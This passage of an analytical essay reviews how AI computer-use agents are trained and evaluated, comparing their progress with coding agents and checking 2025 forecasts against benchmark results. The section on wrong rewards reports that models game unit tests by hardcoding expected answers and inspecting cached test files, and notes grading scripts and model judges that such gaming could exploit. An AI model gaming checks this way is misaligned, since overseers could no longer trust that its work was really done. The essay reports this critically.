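Agents also wrote the tasks. For each one, an agent called the Generator prepared two virtual machines, one in the starting state and one with the task already solved. A separate agent, the Discriminator, wrote the scoring script without seeing the Generator's code, because a script based on that code might check how the Generator had built the answer rather than whether the task was done. The system accepted a task only if the script gave 0 to the starting state and 1 to the solved state, and contained no obvious shortcuts, such as awarding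 points just because a file existed. It discarded any task that didn't meet these conditions within five rounds.

A panel of language models then rejected about 3,100 of the accepted tasks. Trial attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 ruled out another 1,278 that it couldn't solve or that were too easy. That left 32,112 tasks, 38% of which involve more than one application.

The scripts give partial credit. In the employee-number task, a correct formula in the first cell earns 0.4, formulas in the four cells below together earn 0.3, and correct references to the original numbers earn 0.3. An agent that fills in the first cell but doesn't copy the formula down scores 0.46.

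The team trained two versions of Qwen3.5, an open model, on 10,858 of the tasks. The models first learned to imitate 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then practised on 2,000 virtual machines, making 16 scored attempts at each task. Each update used 128 tasks, so a full run of 1,000 updates involved about 2.05 million attempts. A full run took about five days for either model.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
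|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 35 billion | 397 billion |
| GPU-hours for a full run | 23,040 | 61,440 |
| OSWorld-Verified, before and after | 54.5% → 62.1% | 62.2% → 72.6% |
| WebArena, before and after | 40.8% → 44.5% | 54.0% → 56.0% |

At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the runs would cost about $69,000 and $184,000, or between 3 and 9 cents per rollout. These figures exclude the cost of the virtual machines and of generating the tasks. The paper is inconsistent about what limits training speed. According to one passage, rollouts aren't the bottleneck, but according to another, the training hardware is comparatively idle while it waits for them.

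The improvement seems to come from practice rather than from copying Claude. In a separate experiment, the smaller model scored about 53% on OSWorld-Verified after the imitation stage, slightly below the original model's 54.5%, and rose only when it started practising. It ended up level with the untrained larger model, which has about ten times as many parameters.

### Practice and unfamiliar software

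The gain on OSWorld-Verified is weak evidence that the models can handle unfamiliar software, because CUA-Gym includes some of the same programs, such as LibreOffice Calc and the VS Code editor. WebArena is a better test because it uses copies of websites that don't appear among the 94 imitations. The two models gained only 3.7 and 2.0 points on it. Wang and colleagues ran their largest experiments only once, so a gain of two points could be chance.

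ByteDance's results are more encouraging. In *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, most of the interface practice tasks took place in a web browser, but the model's score also rose from 43.0% to 47.5% on desktop tasks in OSWorld and from 64.6% to 73.3% on Android phone tasks. The final model combines several separately trained versions, including one trained with a terminal and other tools, so browser practice may not explain all of the improvement.

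Practice with text tools also helped a model use the screen. ByteDance trained one model to look for information only through the screen, and another to do it sometimes through the screen alone and sometimes with tools as well. The second model did better on a screen-only test, despite half as much screen practice. *RecreationWorld* (2026), whose practice tasks combine screen work and code, also reports initial evidence of gains on outside benchmarks for both coding and computer use. If skills carry over between screens and text, computer use is less of a separate problem than Patel feared.

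A laboratory also has to decide whether to build more environments or record more practice in the ones it has. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the smaller model to imitate successful attempts by Claude. Going from 10 environments to 80 while keeping the number of recordings at 3,000 helped a little, and doubling the recordings to 6,000 across the 80 environments helped much more. The experiment can't show, as they conclude, that extra recordings can't replace a wider range of software, because they never tried 6,000 recordings in 10 environments.

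### Recordings of computer use

Patel was right that recorded computer use is scarce. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in an unrelated project also called *SCALECUA*, assembled one of the largest open collections of computer-use data, covering six operating systems. It has 17.1 million examples of locating controls and 471,000 of understanding screens, but only 19,000 recordings of whole sequences of actions, averaging nine steps. More than 15,000 of those recordings have no clear overall goal. The researchers had found that a program choosing actions at random explored more screens than leading AI models did.

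Training on this collection raised a model's score on WebArena-Lite-v2, a set of browser tasks, by 26.6 points to 47.4%, and its score on ScreenSpot-Pro by 10.7 points. So even short, often aimless recordings are useful. However, *OmegaUse* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found serious noise, such as boxes drawn in the wrong place, in nearly 40% of the raw examples from six public collections of data for locating controls.

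Tutorial videos are a much larger source, but they don't come with a list of clicks and keystrokes. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) describes a model that detects these actions in the video and works out their details, such as where a click landed. The model recovered 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube videos. Further pretraining on these steps raised a computer-use model's score on OSWorld-Verified from 9.3% to 15.8%. *Watch and Learn* (2025) uses a similar approach, inferring each action from the screens before and after it.

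These are real gains from a low starting point, but the amount of data is still tiny for a language model. At 1,500 tokens per screenshot, 1.52 million steps come to about 2.3 billion tokens, less than a six-thousandth of the 15 trillion that Patel cites for Llama 3.

Developers can also pay people to record their work, but they first have to know what to record. The ByteDance team found that public data often showed what people did but not why. It tried adding explanations to finished recordings, but the annotators could rarely reconstruct what they had been thinking. It then installed recording software on the annotators' own computers and asked them to talk through their work as they did it. The team recorded experts doing complex tasks and novices struggling with unfamiliar ones, since the novices' mistakes and searches show how a person learns a new program. Once the team had found a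 format that worked, getting more data was mostly a matter of paying people.

The missing recordings matter less once a model can finish some tasks by itself, because it can then generate training data by practicing. One full CUA-Gym run involves about a hundred times as many attempts as Liu and colleagues' whole collection, and a script scores each attempt.

### How long the methods took

The objection about slow methods is harder to assess because it is a prediction of delay rather than failure. The basic algorithm carried over quickly from mathematics and coding. ByteDance published its results three months after Patel's essay, and by May 2026 CUA-Gym had used a similar approach to raise an open model, Qwen3.5, from 62.2% to 72.6% on OSWorld-Verified. Most of the final score therefore came from the starting model.

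ByteDance used PPO, an algorithm in which a second network predicts how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. At first, this network's predictions tended to be high when the actual reward was low, so the team had to train it separately before the main training. ByteDance still preferred PPO to GRPO, a simpler method that compares attempts within a group, because PPO gave higher and steadier rewards.

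Yet two later teams, Wang and colleagues and Lv and colleagues, compared attempts within a group and scored higher than ByteDance, though they started from newer models. Wang and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation that Tang and colleagues had used for single clicks, because it magnifies noise when all the attempts score nearly the same. So several methods work, but the field hasn't agreed on the best one. That fits Patel's view that refinement takes time, but it doesn't suggest that progress on computer use depended on an idea nobody had.

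### When the reward is wrong

A script can run without errors and still give the wrong score. The example script that Wang and colleagues print for the employee-number task looks for five zeros in the text of each formula. A formula with six zeros also contains five, so an agent that produced six-digit numbers would get full marks. But an agent that correctly wrote the format as REPT("0",5), which also produces five zeros, would get only 0.3.

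The script has this weakness because it checks the formula instead of the result. A unit test that compared the output with "00042" would catch the extra zero and accept either correct formula, and a better desktop script could do the same. The agreement test between the two agents probably missed the error because it tried only the starting state and one correct solution, and not an almost correct solution, which would have exposed it.

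Checks of the final state also don't cover how the agent reached it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scripts can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive one that ends in the same state. An agent could delete the workbook, create a new one with the right cells and still get full marks, though in a real office it might have destroyed other sheets. The script also presses Ctrl+S before it checks the file, so an agent that forgets to save isn't penalized.

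When no script can check the result, developers can use a model to judge it. For open-ended tasks on 690 websites, ByteDance used UI-TARS-2 itself as the judge, giving it the text history of the attempt and the last five screenshots. On 300 attempts labelled by people, it scored 83.8 on F1, which combines the share of its passes that were correct with the share of real successes it found. Many of its mistakes were false passes. Such a judge may also miss early errors, since much of the history is the agent's own account.

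ByteDance's model improved anyway, and manual checks found no substantial cheating. The team suggests that failed attempts still contain many good steps, so a false pass often rewards useful behaviour. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, cite earlier research in which false passes made training unstable. Both findings could be right. Scattered mistakes by the judge mostly add noise, but if the judge always accepts the same kind of false claim, a model can learn to make that claim. *VeriCUA* (October 2026) proposes a way to make such rewards more reliable.

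Unit tests can also reward wrong solutions. A model could pass the employee-number test with a function that stores the expected answers and returns "00042" whenever it receives 42. Models do cheat this way, and Douglas told Patel that they also look through cached Python files to see what a test checks. He still considers unit tests much cleaner than human ratings. Unit tests are also faster to repeat than many desktop checks. A program can run the same function on hundreds of new inputs in seconds, while trying a desktop agent on a hundred new workbooks takes a hundred more rollouts.

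### New methods or more environments

For tasks that take up to about a hundred turns and leave a result that a script can read, the evidence suggests that the main limits are training environments and money. Wang and colleagues trained the smaller model on about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, and the largest set gave the best results, with no sign of levelling off. If the known methods were exhausted, the gains should flatten as developers add tasks. The result is more consistent with a shortage of practice tasks, though it comes from only one series of runs.

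That supply isn't especially expensive for a large laboratory. If an expert needed two hours per task, writing all 32,112 CUA-Gym tasks by hand would take about 64,000 hours, or $6.4 million at $100 an hour. In the same interview, Patel put the cost of training a base model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies such as Mechanize build practice environments to meet this demand from AI laboratories. Douglas described a trade-off between spending on computing and paying people to provide rewards and intermediate steps. AI agents that write environments now offer a cheaper alternative to both.

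Longer work may also need better methods. When an attempt of 300 steps fails at step 290, a reward based only on the result discourages the 289 good steps along with the bad one. Over many attempts, training should still reinforce the good steps overall, but that may take an impractical number of rollouts. *PRO-CUA* (2026) rewards individual steps instead, though its experiments cover only web tasks. Partial credit and shorter starting tasks also help if someone can define the stages. For a tax return, someone has to decide which expenses count before writing the check that grades the task.

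The imitation applications also leave out logins, slow networks, rare server errors and other things that a working agent will meet. Developers can add many of these with extra work, but they can't copy every company's private software. Patel made the related point that his own editors became good at their jobs without a practice environment for each part of the work. The small gains on WebArena suggest that practice in one set of applications doesn't yet save a laboratory much of the work of building others, while ByteDance's results on phones suggest that it might.

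## How far computer use has trailed coding, and the forecasts of 2025

If computer use trails coding mainly because it lacks practice environments and money, it should catch up as laboratories spend more on it. On short tasks, it has trailed coding by less than a year. It is much further behind in the length of task an agent can complete, and that gap may not be closing.

### The same marks, months apart

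SWE-bench Verified is a coding test of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a problem if its change passes the project's tests. The table shows the first Claude model to pass each mark on this test and on OSWorld-Verified. The coding scores and dates come from Anthropic's launch announcements. The OSWorld figures come from Yutori's copy of the official leaderboard, except Opus 4.8's, which is from *OSWORLD 2.0*.

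| Mark | SWE-bench Verified | OSWorld-Verified | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version), October 2024: 49.0% | Claude Sonnet 4, July 2025: 41.4% | 9 months |
| 60% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025: 62.3% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, October 2025: 62.9% | 8 months |
| 70% | Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025: 72.7% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, March 2026: 72.1% | 10 months |
| 80% | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025: 80.9% | Claude Opus 4.8, by June 2026: 83.5% | 7 months |

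The true lag is probably a month or two shorter in some rows, because the leaderboard dates are later than the models' release dates. Sonnet 4, for example, came out in May 2025, but OSWorld-Verified did not open until July.

However, scores on the two tests are not directly comparable. According to Epoch AI, OSWorld tasks take people a median of about 112 seconds, while a SWE-bench problem can take a programmer from a few minutes to several hours. So when Claude passed 70% on OSWorld, it was doing much shorter tasks than when it passed 70% on SWE-bench. OSWorld has also kept changing. Epoch AI found that its maintainers updated another 10% of the instructions after the July 2025 revision.

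### The gap in task length

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, compares them with people by the length of task they can do. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires skilled people to do each task, averages their successful times, and runs the agent on the same task six times. It then fits a curve for the agent's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t. The curve has this form:

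p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

METR's main measurements cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity, but in 2025 it applied the same method to other kinds of work. METR (2026), a list of the measure's limitations, reports that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of the models' poor perception. An agent that could handle one-hour programming tasks would manage screen tasks of only 36 to 90 seconds.

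METR also found similar exponential growth across domains. If two horizons double at the same rate, the shorter one stays a fixed number of doublings behind, which is 5.3 if the longer horizon is 40 times the shorter and 6.6 if it is 100 times. The software horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026), which would put computer use between three and four years behind. But in the nine months after METR published its original study, the software horizon grew about sixfold, or one doubling every three and a half months. At that pace, the same ratios would mean a lag of about a year and a half to two years.

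We can check the ratio roughly against OSWorld. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's software horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. If its computer-use horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter, it is about 3 to 7 minutes. UiPath's screen agent, built on Opus 4.5, completed 67.1% of OSWorld's tasks, which is plausible for a horizon in that range because the tasks mostly take people about two minutes.

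METR's update log contains no newer comparison across domains, but the two OSWorld benchmarks allow a crude one because they give success rates on tasks of about two minutes and about 1.6 hours. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the short tasks and 20.6% on the long ones. Fitting METR's curve to those two points gives a time horizon of about 16 minutes. Opus 5 scored 83.4% on the short tasks and either 31.4% or 44.3% on the long ones, depending on the leaderboard entry, which gives a time horizon of 27 or 59 minutes.

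By May 2026, METR's measurements of software horizons had reached 16 hours, the point beyond which METR calls them unreliable. Sixteen hours is 60 times the computer-use estimate for Opus 4.8 and 16 to 36 times the estimates for Opus 5. The latest models' software horizons may be far longer than 16 hours, so the smaller ratios for Opus 5 don't show that the gap is narrowing. The computer-use estimates could also be wrong by a factor of two or three, since each uses only two points from tests with different scoring rules, and human time is only a rough guide to how hard a screen task is for an agent.

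### Why coding came first

In the interview with Patel, Douglas attributed the lag to the laboratories' priorities. He called coding "immensely valuable right now and somewhat more tractable", and reasoned that an extra researcher could therefore contribute more there than in computer use. He also thought researchers prefer tests of intelligence they respect. They are impressed when a model beats them at AIME, a mathematics competition, but don't much care if it builds a better Excel model. He said the laboratories were short of people everywhere and had nowhere near a thousand working on computer use.

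This explanation rests only partly on what laboratories chose to do. "More tractable" means easier, so difficulty is one of Douglas's own reasons for the order. If laboratories put coding first because it was easier, the dates in the table would look much the same as if computer use were harder to learn.

Better evidence comes from cases where people worked on computer use without changing the main model. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, completed 23.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified on its own in July 2025. It completed 51.0% when paired with Jedi-7B, a small model that finds controls on the screen, and 56.0% in Agent S2.5, a harness from the company Simular. So o3 could already plan many of these tasks, and outside teams supplied much of what it lacked. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score also rose, from 72.1% to 81.5%, in a harness from the company Pointer that also let it run code.

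Holo3-35B-A3B, which H Company built for computer use, was the first system to score above 80% on the official leaderboard. Its score dates from April 2026, when the best general model listed had 73.1%. This suggests that concentrated work can produce a high score months earlier. It doesn't prove that Holo3 would do better than general models in an office, because a specialised model can be tuned to a public test.

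The large laboratories' effort is harder to measure. Claude's OSWorld-Verified score rose by 6 points from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and then by more than 21 points from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic may have moved people to computer use, or the new model may have been better at everything. Anthropic also bought Vercept, which a reader commenting on Epoch AI's analysis took as an attempt to solve harder problems of perception. The purchase suggests that Anthropic cared more about computer use than Douglas had described in May 2025, but we can't infer from it how much the purchase contributed to later progress.

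### What the two researchers predicted

Patel pressed Douglas and Bricken for predictions with dates. The table quotes them and includes Patel's own forecast from his June 2025 essay. The outcomes reflect evidence up to November 2026.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can "go on Photoshop and add three sequential effects": "Totally" (Douglas) | May 2026 | Probably met |
| "Flight booking is totally solved": "Yeah, totally" (Douglas) | May 2026 | Probably not met as worded |
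| "Will it be able to click through TurboTax? I think yes" (Douglas) | May 2026 | Probably met |
| It won't do taxes "with a high degree of trust" (Douglas) | May 2026 | Probably correct |
| "Reliably fill out your receipts" for company expense reports: "Absolutely" (Douglas) | End of 2026 | Not met on the evidence so far |
| It will tell the user where it is unsure: "Yeah", but "somewhat tricky, to do this all the time" (Douglas) | End of 2026 | Sometimes, but not dependably |
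| It will do the whole tax return reliably, "if someone cares about it" (Douglas) | End of 2026 | Not testable as stated |
| It will do a small firm's taxes end to end, at even odds (Patel) | 2028 | Open |

Most of these verdicts rely on results from related tasks. OSWorld uses GIMP instead of Photoshop, but applying three effects is about the size of an OSWorld task, and the best system had scored above 80% on those by April 2026. Using tax software mostly means entering facts in boxes, and agents on OSWorld 2.0 did similar work in an old expense portal and a visa application. The agents often entered something wrong, but Douglas had said only that an agent would get through the forms, and had warned that it might miss something.

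"Totally solved" is a stronger claim. In June 2026, leading agents still failed about one in six short OSWorld tasks. Booking sites can also have moving pop-ups, like the drifting advertisement in OSWorld 2.0. In the interview, Bricken had called the internet "kind of a hostile place" because of cookie notices and similar interruptions. An agent could probably book many flights by May 2026, but a traveller would have been unwise to let it pay without checking.

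The OSWorld 2.0 expense claim is the most direct test of the expense forecast, and the agent in the published attempt submitted it with mistakes. The best model listed by November may be able to complete that claim, and many real expense reports need only a few receipts and a short form. But Douglas said "reliably", and a model that leaves more than half of such workflows unfinished is far from reliable.

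Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that an agent is reliable, and neither would completing a single expense claim, though failing one can show that it is unreliable. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

Agents also don't reliably raise their doubts. In the visa task, Opus 4.7 asked the user for a corrected certificate, which is what Douglas had in mind. In another OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent noticed that only about 398 MB of disk space was left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway and filled the disk. Another agent uploaded a project to GitLab with a secret key that somebody had left in one of its files. Mistakes like these would matter a great deal to someone who had given an agent access to their bank account and email to prepare a tax return.

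Douglas's forecast for coding did better. He expected that between the end of 2025 and May 2026, agents would do close to a day's work for a junior engineer, or a couple of hours of competent independent work. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of nearly five hours exceeded the lower of those estimates in 2025, although METR warns that such a horizon doesn't mean we can hand over every task of that length. Douglas said in May 2025 that he had expected agents to be somewhat better at computer use by then, and called the shortfall "a sort of temporary lapse".

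### "If someone cares about it"

In his essay, Patel summarised the forecast as reliable computer use by the end of 2026, including an agent that prepares a tax return from emails and receipts and then submits it. His guests had claimed less. They agreed without conditions that agents would handle expense reports, but Douglas said the full tax return depended on whether someone at a lab cared enough to train a model on the tax code.

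Patel reasonably objected that this was "not a real prediction". If agents still can't do taxes at the end of 2026, Douglas can say that nobody cared. Bricken replied that it was a prediction, because the work isn't hard and mainly requires connecting the agent to the right accounts and a memory system. He also noted that people can do a yearly chore like taxes themselves, so there may be little demand for such a system. That is plausible, but it makes the condition even harder to check, because a laboratory could ignore taxes for reasons unrelated to their difficulty.

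Douglas said that clicking through tax software and searching a user's email would be solved with "one person-month of effort". If each practice task took two hours to write, one person could write about 80 in a month. The CUA-Gym team used 10,858 to raise its larger model's OSWorld-Verified score by about ten points. AI agents can write practice tasks much faster, and a good harness can help without any training, so a month of work might produce a useful tax assistant, but it seems far too little to produce one that people could trust.

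We also don't know how much labs must prioritize each job for models to learn it. A recent example from robotics suggests this may matter less than Douglas's answer implies. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) reports that in an early evaluation, GPT-6 Astra outperformed specially trained systems on many robotics benchmarks without further training for those tasks. The evaluations differed in how much task knowledge the model received and how many actions it could take, and OpenAI may have included robot data in its general training. But if general improvement carries over this well, agents could learn to do taxes without any lab prioritizing taxes. That would support Douglas's view that computer use is not a special problem, but weaken his explanation that it lagged because labs neglected it.

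Patel's forecast has no such condition. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes, including chasing missing invoices, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. He compared computer use in 2025 to GPT-2 and expected impressive but impractical demonstrations in 2026 and 2027.

Opus 5's rough horizons of 59 and 27 minutes are 5.3 and 6.5 doublings short of a 40-hour week. If the horizon doubles every three and a half months, agents would reach a week between mid-2028 and late 2028. If it doubles every seven months, they would get there between late 2029 and late 2030. So Patel's date depends on computer use improving at the faster pace. Even then, agents would have only a 50% chance of finishing the job, which is too low for a tax return. The calculation also leaves out emailing suppliers for missing invoices, because METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth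 with people.
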